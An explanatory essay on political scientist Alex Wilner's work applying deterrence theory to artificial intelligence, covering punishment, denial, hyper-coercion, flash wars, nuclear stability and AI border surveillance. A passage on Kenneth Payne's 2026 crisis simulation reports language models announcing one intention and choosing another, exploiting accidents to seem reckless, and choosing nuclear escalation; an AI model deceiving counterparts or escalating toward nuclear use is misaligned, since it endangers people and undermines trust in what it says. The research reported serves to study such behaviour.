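# Alex Wilner on artificial intelligence and deterrence theory

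## Wilner's work on deterrence and how AI entered it

Alex Wilner is a Canadian political scientist who studies deterrence, the use of threats to persuade an adversary not to do something. He teaches at Carleton University's Norman Paterson School of International Affairs in Ottawa. Since 2018 he has examined how artificial intelligence changes what states can threaten, how well they can defend themselves, and how clearly an opponent can judge both. He came to deterrence by studying terrorism, whereas most people associate it with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. This background explains much of his later approach to AI, since in both cases he asked how far a theory built for nuclear-armed states could apply to other problems.

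### From terrorism to AI

Wilner was a doctoral candidate at Dalhousie University when he began studying whether terrorists can be deterred. In 2006 President George W. Bush had told an audience at West Point that terrorists "cannot be deterred" because they had no borders to protect or capital to defend. In the conference paper *Global Counterterrorism*, Wilner (2008) explained why many scholars agreed. A fighter who welcomes death has little to fear from retaliation, and a group without territory has no "return address" at which to aim it. Wilner argued against treating a terrorist group as a single actor. Such a group needs financiers, recruiters, forgers, bomb-makers and often a friendly government, and few of these people want to die for the cause. Threats may therefore deter the person who pays for the explosives even if they don't deter the suicide bomber.

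Wilner expanded that argument into an edited volume in 2012 and a book, *Deterring Rational Fanatics*, in 2015, the year he joined the Norman Paterson School. He then turned to cyberspace, where attackers can hide their identities. His Carleton University profile lists grants for work on state and non-state cyber deterrence from 2016 onwards.

Wilner then turned to AI with the AI Deterrence project, which Canada's Department of National Defence funded. Wilner and Babb's *New Technologies and Deterrence* (2021) lists two grants from the department's innovation programme, IDEaS, for 2018/19 and 2020/21, and one from its policy research programme, MINDS, for 2019/20. Casey Babb was then a doctoral student at Carleton. The university's profile of Wilner lists another MINDS grant in 2025, so work on the subject has continued beyond the original project.

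In May 2019 the project held a stakeholder meeting in Ottawa. Wilner and Babb thank its participants for asking how a state communicates a capability that is a computer program, a question that recurs in the later work. A two-day conference at Carleton, titled "AI: Implications for Defence, National Security & Intelligence", followed on 24 and 25 February 2020. At the time, Wilner said in Carleton University's *New Research Explores AI's Implications for Defence, National Security and Intelligence* that "the nexus between AI and deterrence has barely been explored". He expected AI to make a coercive message more certain and more severe, but added that "we don't know yet".

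The conference also gives some idea of the project's sources. Carleton University's agenda for the event (2020) lists Joe Burton, a New Zealand security scholar, and Simona Soare, then an analyst at the European Union's security studies institute. Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021) quote both on what AI can and cannot deter in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*. That article draws on dozens of interviews and consultations in North America, Europe, Israel and elsewhere. Such interviews are a sensible way to study a subject that governments keep secret, but they record what informed people expect, not cases in which AI deterred someone. Wilner and Babb call their own chapter "structured speculation".

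### What counts as deterrence

Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence, which means using threats to make an adversary do something it would otherwise avoid. Warning a government not to shelter a terrorist group is deterrence, while ordering it to expel a group that already lives there is compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Wilner follows closely here, pointed out that successful compellence is easier to observe because the target visibly does something. When deterrence succeeds, there is nothing to see, so an observer cannot easily tell whether the threat played any part.

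The party that issues the threat is the defender, and the party that decides whether to act despite it is the challenger. Wilner describes the challenger's decision in words, as a weighing of costs and benefits by a more or less rational actor. A simple inequality captures the same idea. The challenger acts when

p × B − q × C > N

where B is what success would be worth to the challenger, p is the chance it sees of succeeding, C is the harm that retaliation would do, q is the chance it sees of the defender retaliating, and N is what it expects if it holds back. All five are the challenger's own estimates. A defender who has misjudged them may threaten the wrong thing.

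Deterrence by punishment works on q and C through the defender's threat of retaliation. Wilner's example from terrorism is the overthrow of the Taliban government in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001, which showed other state sponsors what they risked. His 2008 paper named Libya, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria as governments that seemed to have understood the risk, though outsiders can hardly check such a judgement about motives.

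Deterrence by denial changes p by convincing the challenger that the act will not achieve its aim. Airport security is a familiar example. After 2001 a hijacker could no longer count on carrying a box cutter aboard, and after a failed shoe bombing in December of that year, explosives also became harder to smuggle through checkpoints. In 2006 plotters planned to use liquid bombs instead. Wilner asked whether governments should count that as influence at all, since the plotters had changed their method but kept their goal.

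Deterrence by delegitimization is Wilner's own addition. He proposed it in 2011 and developed it with Jerry Mark Long in 2014. The defender attacks the beliefs, justifications or reputation that the target depends on. In his chapter in *Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2024, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart), Wilner explains the idea through al-Qaida's suicide attacks. Islamic law largely treats suicide as a sin, so the group has to argue in religious terms that its bombers are an exception. If others refute that argument in the same terms, al-Qaida risks losing recruits and sympathisers, and its leaders may hold back for fear of the backlash.

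This may not be a separate kind of deterrence. Several scholars whom Wilner cites classify it as denial, because a group that loses supporters becomes less able to succeed. Tim Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik write of social and psychological costs, which sounds more like punishment. Wilner concedes that the concept is "still rather fuzzy" but defends it by arguing that it targets what terrorists believe, while punishment and denial target what they value or want. The distinction is clearest when would-be bombers hold back because they conclude that the act is forbidden, even though no one has threatened them and the bomb would still go off.

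These definitions can be tested against a perfect defence, one that stops every attack. Following Schelling, Wilner says that such a defence defeats attackers rather than deterring them, because deterrence leaves the challenger a choice about whether to act. "Defeat is not deterrence," he writes in his 2024 chapter. By this standard, the United States defeated the Taliban government in 2001, and if it deterred anyone, it deterred the governments that were watching. In practice the same defence can do both, since stopping one attacker may persuade the next not to try. An AI system that intercepts a smuggler's boat has only enforced the law, but it deters if other smugglers expect interception and do not sail. Wilner and Babb's idea of hyper-coercion, in which AI lets a state foresee and forestall an adversary's next move, includes both defeat and deterrence.

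### Five conditions for a threat to work

Wilner's 2019 paper for NATO gives five prerequisites for deterrence, and the 2024 chapter restates them with small changes. One is that the challenger must be rational enough to change its behaviour in response to a threat. It need not calculate perfectly, and a willingness to die for a cause does not by itself rule out such rationality.

Deterrence also requires both sides to prefer, to some degree, that violence not happen. If both would rather fight, threats can't deter them. This was a problem in counterterrorism, since the United States had vowed to destroy al-Qaida regardless of what it did next. *Fencing in Warfare*, a later article on the same problem, offers two ways around it. A state can direct its threats at the many other people who take part in terrorism, and it can try to deter particular forms of violence even in open war.

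The defender must also communicate its threat, and the message has to include reassurance. "Do this and I will punish you" must also mean "hold back and I will not". If the challenger expects punishment either way, N in the inequality drops to the level of the threat and the challenger gains nothing from restraint. Wilner's 2008 example of poor communication is the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. During the 1990s Israel had made some limits clear, and Hezbollah had mostly confined its attacks to soldiers in and around the border zone. Israel then changed its limits without saying so. Hezbollah seized soldiers at the border, and Israel responded with a month-long war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that the group would not have acted had it known this would happen. The war had wrecked Lebanon, which gave Nasrallah a strong reason to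 say so, but the remark fits Wilner's argument.

The fourth condition is that the challenger believes the defender has both the capability and the resolve to carry out the threat. The last is that the defender knows who the adversary is. A defender cannot easily warn, reassure or punish someone it cannot identify, so anonymity makes deterrence difficult in cyberspace. AI affects nearly all of these conditions, though not always in the same direction. For instance, a defender may have software that helps identify an attacker but be unable to risk revealing how powerful it is.

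### Deterring with AI, and deterring AI

Wilner studies deterrence *with* AI, in which a government uses the technology to watch, predict, defend or strike in order to prevent acts ranging from smuggling to nuclear attack. A newer debate concerns threats against the development of AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under their proposal, if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. States expect this, so none makes the bid. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply.

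The two subjects are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. In the malfunction proposal, developing AI is the forbidden act, and the saboteur might need no AI at all. Wilner's conditions still apply, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask for several things those conditions would require, such as clearly communicated steps of escalation and some transparency about data centres. The rule about defeat also applies, because the threat of sabotage can deter a rival, but once saboteurs have wrecked the project, the rival no longer has a choice. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as a prime example of the "hype" about military AI's effect on deterrence.

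### Can the old theory cope?

Scholars of deterrence commonly divide their field into waves. The first came with nuclear weapons at the start of the Cold War. The second, in the 1950s, introduced game theory and most of the field's working concepts, including punishment, denial and compellence. From the mid-1970s, a third wave tested these ideas against historical cases and added the psychology of decision-makers. Interest fell in the 1990s, but the attacks of 2001 set off a fourth wave, which studied terrorists, criminals, pirates and hackers and includes Wilner's early work. Sweijs and Frans Osinga, who edited the Dutch military yearbook that included Wilner and Babb's chapter, see the beginnings of a fifth wave, with new technology among its main concerns.

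This history gives Wilner confidence. Deterrence theory has adapted to each new danger, and he expects it to adapt to AI; in the words of the 2024 chapter, it "never goes stale because it never stops moving". He has a point, but a theory can also adapt too easily. Michael Rühle made a related complaint in a review of the yearbook that The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies republished. Criticizing a chapter that widened deterrence to include persuasion, he warned that a new wave would need more than new terminology and a stretched definition. Wilner's 2008 paper shows how the problem can arise. It argues that the September 2001 attacks were not a failure of deterrence, because Washington had never sent al-Qaida a credible threat. That may well be right as history, but if scholars explain every failure this way afterwards, no failure can count against the theory.

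James Johnson treats the fifth wave as a conceptual break, whereas Wilner sees one more adjustment. Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, argues that existing theories of deterrence are "not applicable" once intelligent machines are involved, because those theories assume human beings who reason, perceive and send each other subtle signals. He writes mainly about nuclear weapons. He argues that machines shorten the time for decision and may misread actions a human rival meant as restraint, so a crisis can escalate without anyone choosing it. He also admits that the discussion is largely speculative, since nobody has yet seen AI at work in a real nuclear crisis.

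Johnson and Wilner agree on a good deal. Johnson says deterrence requires rationality, perceived capacity and resolve, and a threat that comes with reassurance. These conditions overlap with much of Wilner's list. Wilner and Babb also warn that replacing human judgement with opaque computation could undermine deterrence. Johnson and Wilner disagree about whether AI makes the conditions harder to meet or makes them the wrong conditions. To win the argument, Johnson would have to show threats failing or succeeding in ways the conditions cannot explain, because a machine rather than a person had weighed the threat. Listing new dangers is not enough, since the old theory already predicts failure when signals are missed or misread. Wilner has to predict which AI-backed threats will work and be right more often than chance.

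Wilner's position looks more defensible where AI sifts intelligence and a person still decides, but it gets weaker as machines on both sides begin to choose the response.

In 2019 it was easy to leave that second situation for later. The NATO paper treated general AI, meaning a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work, as science fiction. It studied narrow AI, which engineers build for a specific task such as recognising faces or sorting images. This kept the theory simple, because AI was a tool and the defender and the challenger were still people. By 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues were treating machines that vastly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as a problem for present-day national strategy. As of late 2026, general-purpose models work across many fields and can carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision, well beyond the narrow tools Wilner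 set out to study.

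## How AI could strengthen or weaken military deterrence

Wilner and Babb expect AI to help a defender stop attacks and retaliate for them. Better defence would strengthen deterrence by lowering p, the challenger's estimate of its chance of success, and stronger retaliation would do so by raising C, the harm the challenger expects to suffer. But challengers can use AI too, and if it helps one side react faster, the other may have less time to think.

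### Defence and retaliation

In missile defence, the defender has to detect a launch, work out where the missile is going, choose an interceptor and fire it, sometimes within minutes. Many ships and bases already have weapons that do this automatically while a person supervises and can intervene. If AI makes such weapons faster and more accurate, fewer missiles will get through, and a challenger who knows this may decide that an attack is pointless. The defence can't deter a challenger who doesn't know about it, even though it might still stop the attack.

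Wilner and Babb apply the same reasoning to computer networks, where a defender's AI might keep intruders out so persistently that they stop trying. But intruders can also use AI to find weaknesses and write code that exploits them. Lonergan expects AI to increase the speed and scale of both attack and defence. If it does, much will depend on whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them.

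On deterrence by punishment, Wilner and Babb point to saturation tactics, in which thousands of small, cheap drones attack together. A ship can shoot at only so many drones at once and carries a limited supply of interceptors. If it can stop 200 drones and the enemy sends 1,000, 800 get through. Even if the ship doubles its capacity, 600 do. Software makes the tactic practical, since human pilots could hardly coordinate thousands of aircraft fast enough. Some weapons already choose their own targets within limits. An operator sends the Israeli Harpy drone to an area for a set time, and the drone selects which enemy radar to destroy.

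A defender with such a swarm could threaten serious damage even to a well-protected enemy. But a challenger could use the same kind of swarm to attack first, which raises p. Wilner and Babb acknowledge that swarms may give challengers a tool that is hard to deflect. They also quote the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who thinks these tactics could end the near-impunity that US forces have enjoyed for decades. Swarms therefore make retaliation more frightening but defence less reliable, so they could strengthen or weaken deterrence overall.

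### Does cheaper fighting make threats more credible?

AI could also make some threats more believable by making them easier for the defender to carry out. Sending an army overseas requires planners to coordinate transport, supplies, communications and training, and an adversary may doubt that they can manage it. Wilner and Babb think AI could make such operations more feasible, which would make the threat of them more persuasive.

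This is one of their more modest and better supported claims. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who argue that AI will help armed forces most with organisation, planning and logistics and will not replace human judgement in war. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) likewise places the vast majority of military AI applications in support roles. When AI improves logistics, the adversary can also see troops arriving sooner or in larger numbers without learning anything about the software, which avoids a difficulty that affects other uses of AI.

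Machines can take over missions that are too dangerous or too long for a human crew. Wilner and Babb expect this to strengthen threats, because leaders who hesitate to send people to near-certain death could send machines instead. In *Blood and robots*, Erik Gartzke (2019) gives a reason to expect the opposite. He starts by asking why the two sides in a war don't settle beforehand and avoid the fighting, since most wars end in some kind of settlement anyway. One answer is that neither knows how strong or determined the other is, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Fighting reveals this information. A government that keeps going despite heavy losses, for example, shows how much it cares about the outcome.

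A battle between machines would show which side has the more capable forces, but it would show little about resolve unless the material losses were high compared with the stakes. Gartzke contrasts this with a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation and then kill the citizens whom the computer counts as casualties. Such a war would reveal resolve but not military strength. To the extent that machines make fighting cheaper, Gartzke expects conflict to become more frequent but less definitive.

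Both views can be right if the threats differ in size. A threat to destroy a radar station with drones is easy to believe because the defender would lose so little by carrying it out. For the same reason, carrying it out isn't evidence that the defender would send soldiers if the drones failed. AI may therefore raise q, the challenger's estimate of the chance of retaliation, for minor acts, while the challenger learns little about whether the defender would fight a major war.

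### Hyper-coercion

John Allen and Darrell West use the word "hyperwar" for war in which armed forces analyse data and act on them in near real time. Wilner and Babb ask what the same speed would do for coercion. Their idea of hyper-coercion has four steps:

1. AI compares what a challenger has done in the past with what it is doing now, and predicts its next move.
2. The defender acts on the prediction early enough to block the move.
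3. After this has happened often enough, the challenger expects the defender to anticipate it.
4. The challenger gives up on certain actions altogether.

Wilner and Babb call the possible result something like "AI-enhanced general deterrence". Under the rule that defeat is not deterrence, the first two steps only defeat the challenger. Deterrence begins when the challenger changes its expectations. It will change them only if it blames its failures on the defender's foresight. If it blames bad luck or a careless officer, it will try again.

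Acting early also makes reassurance harder. A defender that acts on a prediction may strike a challenger that has done nothing yet and perhaps never would have. If this happens more than once, the challenger learns that restraint does not protect it, and N, the value of holding back, falls. Lonergan has a related worry that the promise to spare an adversary that complies means little if the punishment arrives too fast for anyone to call it off.

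Wilner himself also objected in the NATO paper that a challenger who expects the defender to foresee its usual moves may turn to rash and novel ones. This is plausible because a system that learns from past behaviour has the least data on moves that no one has tried before. Hyper-coercion might then deter routine provocations while encouraging stranger and more dangerous ones. The later article by Wilner, Babb and Davis treats preparing for an adversary's adaptation as a part of deterrence that AI makes harder.

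No public case shows hyper-coercion working between states, but a recent simulation tested its first step. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear posturing started at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450.

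In games without a deadline, the models predicted fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Under a deadline, some forecasts were badly wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then, facing defeat, chose a nuclear campaign. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. In another, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, yet predicted only a threat.

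Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, and language models playing each other are at best a rough guide to how governments behave. The failures still support Wilner's objection. Predictions were good while the opponent behaved as usual, but they were poor when it had the strongest reason to change its behavior, which is when a defender would most need accurate ones.

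Some critics think this limit is permanent. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that more data and computing power cannot overcome it, because machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases, while command in war calls for abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. Payne's results complicate this claim, because the models' explanations of their opponents' behaviour, for instance as bluffing, largely matched what the opponents did. But the models also erred as Hunter and Bowen would expect, by relying on a pattern after the circumstances behind it had changed.

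### Nuclear forces and the fog of war

Accurate prediction could itself be dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping a second-strike capability, which is enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly by hiding. Drawing on workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017, Wilner and Babb argue that if a state comes to believe AI lets a rival find and target all its launchers, it may decide in a crisis to fire its weapons before it loses them. Other states may build more weapons so that some survive.

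Better defences could add to this fear. Wilner and Babb cite Zachary Davis, who points out that a state might seem able to destroy most of a rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest. AI-assisted missile defence could therefore aid denial but also make a nuclear rival more likely to fire first if the rival believes the defence would work, even if it would not.

Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's report on those workshops, has since become the best-known sceptic of the idea that AI will make the battlefield transparent. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal argued that technologies of misdirection were winning out over the promise of seeing everything. Geist developed the case in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviewed at length in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). The book gives two reasons why more data and computing will not remove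 the uncertainty of war. First, some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information, and analysts need a theory of what to ignore, which the data alone cannot supply. Second, every new report has to fit with all the others, and the computing time this requires can rise faster than any army can add computers.

Herbert Lin admires the book but qualifies its argument about computing. The mathematical result applies to the worst case, which a commander may never face, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing than a perfect one. AI could therefore be very useful in an ordinary battle, where finding most of the enemy's tanks is a great help. A strike meant to disarm a nuclear power has to meet a much higher standard. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have less than a 1 per cent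 chance of destroying them all.

The hiding side also has an advantage in using AI. It knows its own forces and can test decoys and other countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as deception systems that combine methods such as deepfakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Lin finds the same pattern in older technology. When missile defences appeared, missile owners added multiple warheads and devices to help the missiles get through, and when radar exposed bombers, their operators used jamming and flew low.

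Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes further practical obstacles to targeting mobile launchers and submarines. An attacker who locates a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can move while the attacker passes on the location and sends a weapon. Tracking submarines would require huge numbers of sensors and better batteries, and underwater communication is difficult.

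The 2026 war between the United States and Iran offers some evidence from outside the nuclear field. According to AI Frontiers, US and Israeli forces used AI to sort through hundreds of thousands of moving objects, and US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran also used AI for targeting. Iranian crews then tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before US drones found them. AI evidently sped up attacks but did not make hiding impossible.

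If Geist is right, AI threatens nuclear deterrence less than Wilner and Babb feared, and hyper-coercion also becomes harder, since a defender cannot forestall moves it cannot see. Deception may make both sides safer when a decoy protects a submarine, but a false signal that looks like an incoming attack could start a nuclear war.

### Flash wars and the pressure to strike first

Wilner and Babb also worry about automated systems reacting to each other. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour amid automated trading. In a "flash war", one side's system would respond to a glitch or a harmless movement, the other side's would respond to that, and serious fighting could begin before anyone had decided to fight. They illustrate this mainly with a fictional war between the United States and China by Matthew Price and colleagues,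 which lasts two hours and ends in a nuclear exchange. Because the story is invented, it isn't evidence of how likely a flash war is.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a RAND war game about a similar problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Gartzke's argument about resolve. But the players had to imagine how future machines would behave, and the game predates today's general-purpose models.

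In Payne's simulation, AI models were the players, and the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. At least one of these accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. Some models tried to exploit this confusion by letting the other side think they were reckless. Payne built the accidents into the game, so their frequency does not indicate how often they would happen in real life. But the models' reactions do show that one system's error could be enough to start a flash war if the other side had good reason to think it was intentional.

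Speed can also give people a reason to attack on purpose. If AI finds a gap in an enemy's defences, the enemy's AI may notice and close it within hours, so the finder gains most by acting at once. Wilner and Babb fear that this would reward whoever strikes first. Horowitz describes a similar pressure on nuclear powers. A government that expects to lose a fast conventional war might plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, before incoming weapons land, or might give local commanders advance authority to fire them.

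Horowitz doubts that most governments would go so far, because leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons and armed forces want systems that work. He also notes that AI could slow a crisis down by recognising a missile launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to decide whether the warning was real. This benefit depends on armed forces using the extra time to think rather than to fire sooner. According to the Pakistani think tank CISS, one NATO programme aims to cut the time between receiving information and making a military decision by more than half. CISS warns that such tools can make war look more calculable than it is.

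A belief that attackers have the advantage can be dangerous even when it is false. Before the First World War, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the offence, and according to AI Frontiers this belief hastened the war. The new technology turned out to favour the defence, and the armies spent years in trenches. Misjudgement is more likely with AI because rivals cannot easily measure each other's software, a difficulty that is the last of the dilemmas in Wilner and Babb's chapter.

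### When AI favours denial and when it favours punishment

Wilner and Babb predict that AI will help both denial and punishment, which makes their forecast hard to refute. They lean towards punishment, citing Payne's earlier work for the view that AI favours attack over defence. (They call him Keith Payne, but the book they cite, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, is by Kenneth Payne, who later ran the crisis simulation.) But an advantage for attackers does not necessarily make punishment work, because it also helps the challenger, who may be able to destroy the defender's forces before they can retaliate. According to Lonergan, researchers have yet to test the conditions under which AI favours denial or punishment.

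Some of those conditions, such as cost, follow from the arguments above. Denial gets harder when the challenger can add another drone for less than the defender spends on stopping it, as in the example of the ship. If AI made each interception cheaper, the advantage could move back to the defender.

How well denial works also depends on the challenger's aim. Gartzke distinguishes conquest, which takes territory or property directly, from coercion, which hurts people until they agree to something. Denial should work better against invasion than against bombardment. A challenger who wants to seize an island has to land forces and keep them supplied, so a defender can ruin the plan without stopping every drone, but a challenger who only wants to frighten a city may succeed if a few get through. Denial also has an advantage over retaliation in cyberspace, because a defender can block an intruder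 without knowing who it is but has to identify the intruder to retaliate.

Deterrence by punishment depends more on resolve. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but won none of its games against the other models, which had learned that it would not use its weapons. More generally, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level threats and strikes. Because every game began with a crisis already under way, that figure reflects how hard it was to make an opponent retreat, which is closer to compellence than to deterrence. It cannot include crises that fear of retaliation might have prevented.

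Retaliation also requires forces that survive a first strike. Horowitz treats confidence in their survival as the main influence on how nuclear powers will use AI. A state that trusts its submarines to survive can check a warning and wait, so it has little reason to automate the decision to retaliate. The reason to automate is much stronger if a state expects to lose its weapons within minutes, even if it knows the software makes mistakes.

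## AI surveillance against smugglers, criminals and terrorists

Wilner and Babb could only speculate about AI in a war between states, but police forces were already using it on the streets. They suggest that a government could set up AI surveillance in city centres, at border crossings and at other sensitive places, and announce that it had done so. Organised criminals, terrorists, foreign spies and disloyal employees might conclude that their plans would probably fail, and give them up. This would be deterrence by denial, and it would depend as much on announcing the surveillance as on the surveillance itself.

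### Jaywalking in Jinan

Their main example is Jinan, a city in eastern China where, they write, facial recognition cut jaywalking by 90 per cent. They cite Synced's *AI Photographs Chinese Jaywalkers Shames Them on Public Screens* (2018), but Xinhua's *Facial recognition installed at Chinese crossroads to tackle jaywalking* (2017) had already attributed the figure to Li Yong of the Jinan traffic police. Li said that cases had fallen from 200 to 20 a day at the junction of Jingshi and Shungeng roads. The cameras went up in early May and Li was speaking by mid-June, so the claim covers about six weeks at one junction. According to Global Voices' *Chinese Cities Are Shaming Jaywalkers With Facial Recognition Software* (2017), Li also spoke of a 90 per cent reduction in general terms, which may be why the figure was later applied to the whole city.

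Xinhua did not report how the police had counted jaywalkers before the cameras arrived, and it did not compare the results with those at junctions without cameras. Some pedestrians may have crossed further down the road instead. The police also had a reason to report good results, since each set of equipment cost about 100,000 yuan and they planned to equip 50 junctions by the end of June.

Still, a large fall at that junction is believable, because everyone waiting to cross can see offenders being caught. An offender's photograph appears at once on a roadside screen. A police officer checks the match against a database, and within 20 minutes the screen also shows part of the offender's ID number and address. The penalty is only a fine of 20 yuan (about three US dollars), half an hour of traffic lessons or 20 minutes helping the police direct traffic. Wilner and Babb wonder whether to call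 this "deterrence by embarrassment".

A terrorist may respond quite differently from a pedestrian, because holding back means giving up a cause rather than losing a few minutes. Pedestrians also cross the same road every day and soon learn what the cameras do, while someone planning a single attack has weeks to look for a way around them. Boaz Ganor (2019), in *Artificial or Human*, a study of AI in Israeli counterterrorism, observes that many lone attackers post on social media beforehand to justify themselves and win prestige. Being shown on a public screen may therefore encourage such attackers instead of embarrassing them. Smugglers are probably closer to the pedestrians, since they want money and can earn it in other ways.

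### The European border study

The AI Deterrence project devoted a case study to smuggling and border security. Between January and March 2020, Wilner's team interviewed experts at Frontex, the EU's border agency, and at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. They also visited the Royal United Services Institute, the EU Institute for Security Studies, the Université Libre de Bruxelles, the Alan Turing Institute, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung.

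The experts all worked on the defender's side or studied the subject from outside, so the study gathered their judgement and did not measure deterrence. To measure deterrence, the team would have needed to know how many people tried to smuggle before and after the technology arrived.

Wilner and Babb's example of the new technology is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran trials at border crossings in Greece, Hungary and Latvia in 2019. Travellers answered questions from an on-screen avatar while software scanned their faces for "micro-expressions", movements lasting a fraction of a second that supposedly reveal lying. If the software flagged a traveller, a border guard would ask further questions.

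Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, give strong reasons to doubt that the lie detector worked. Earlier research had found that judging lies from a person's behaviour is little better than guessing, partly because honest people also make an effort to look honest. The developers trained the software on only 32 role-players. Those told to lie received a false identity and packed a suitcase with soap powder standing in for drugs. In tests on nine pairs of people not used in its training, the software was right on average 74 per cent of the time about liars and 76 per cent about truthful people, but its accuracy with a single liar ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

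Even if the averages held at a real border, most flags would be false, because most travellers tell the truth. Suppose 50 travellers in every 1,000 lie. The software would flag about 37 of them, along with 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so only one flagged person in seven would be a liar. About a quarter of all travellers would have to lie before half the flags were correct.

A poor lie detector might still deter smugglers who believed in it, at least for a while. But about a quarter of the liars would get through unflagged and could tell others, and guards who kept finding nothing on flagged travellers would have little reason to search them carefully. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) reports that no lie detectors or emotion detectors were in service at EU borders by October 2024. iBorderCtrl had not gone beyond a pilot, so it cannot show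 whether AI deters smugglers when border guards use it every day.

### Why better detection may not be enough

One of Wilner and Babb's five early findings from the border study is that AI deters as part of a process. In the later article by Wilner and colleagues, Dave Palmer, formerly of GCHQ and the security service MI5, says "it's unlikely that AI will deter criminals at the borders on the spot". He expects the software to pick out suspicious patterns and pass them to other agencies, whose work would gradually make smuggling harder.

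An illustration with invented numbers, which does not come from Wilner, shows why the rest of the process matters. A smuggler is deciding whether to take a boat across the sea, and goes if

(1 − p) × B − p × C > 0

Here p is the smuggler's estimate of the chance that a patrol will stop the boat. (In the earlier inequality p stood for the chance of success, which is now 1 − p.) B is the gain from a successful trip, C is the penalty for a failed one, and staying at home is worth zero. Let B be 10 and C be 20.

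Suppose that software spots 80 per cent of boats but patrols can reach only a quarter of those it spots. Then p is 0.2, the trip is worth 8 − 4 = +4, and the smuggler sails. Perfect software would raise p only to 0.25, and the trip would still be worth +2.5. If the agency also buys faster patrol boats and p rises to 0.5, the trip is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and the smuggler stays home. With these payoffs, the smuggler is deterred by expecting patrols to stop more than one boat in three.

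### Showing a capability without giving it away

The example so far assumes that the smuggler knows the true odds. If the agency makes its improvements in secret, patrols will stop half the boats, but a smuggler who still believes that p is 0.2 will value the trip at +4 and sail. The agency will defeat more smugglers without deterring any, at least until news of the losses spreads.

Darek Saunders of the European Border and Coast Guard Agency told Wilner and colleagues that governments don't reveal their detection methods, so smugglers cannot tell whether they were caught because of AI, good intelligence or bad luck. Wilner and colleagues treat this as a serious limit on deterrence, but it is probably a bigger problem for researchers than for border agencies. A smuggler who sees half the boats disappear has good reason to stay at home, whether software or an informer found them, unless the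 losses look like bad luck.

Telling smugglers about the system could remedy this, but it can also help them evade it, which Richard Pinch, a former adviser at GCHQ, calls "educating the adversary". If the agency in the example announces that it tracks mobile phones, smugglers may leave theirs ashore. If p then fell to 0.1, the trip would be worth +7, which is more than it was worth before the agency made any improvements.

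Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, recommends letting adversaries know that a system exists while keeping its workings secret. The screens in Jinan do roughly this, since pedestrians can see that the cameras catch people but don't learn how the software recognises a face. A border agency could do the same by publishing how many boats it stops. However, a determined smuggler can still learn by trying different methods and seeing which boats get through.

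Some methods keep working even when the adversary understands them. Roy Lindelauf's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age* (2021), which appeared in the same yearbook as Wilner and Babb's chapter, describes an island where smugglers can land drugs at either of two places. The police can watch only one at a time, and place A can take twice as large a shipment as place B. The best plan is to choose at random each day, watching A a third of the time and B two thirds. The smugglers would then lose a large shipment one time in three at A, or a half-sized one two times in three at B, so their average loss is the same at both. The police could publish these odds without helping the smugglers, provided nobody could predict the choice on a given day.

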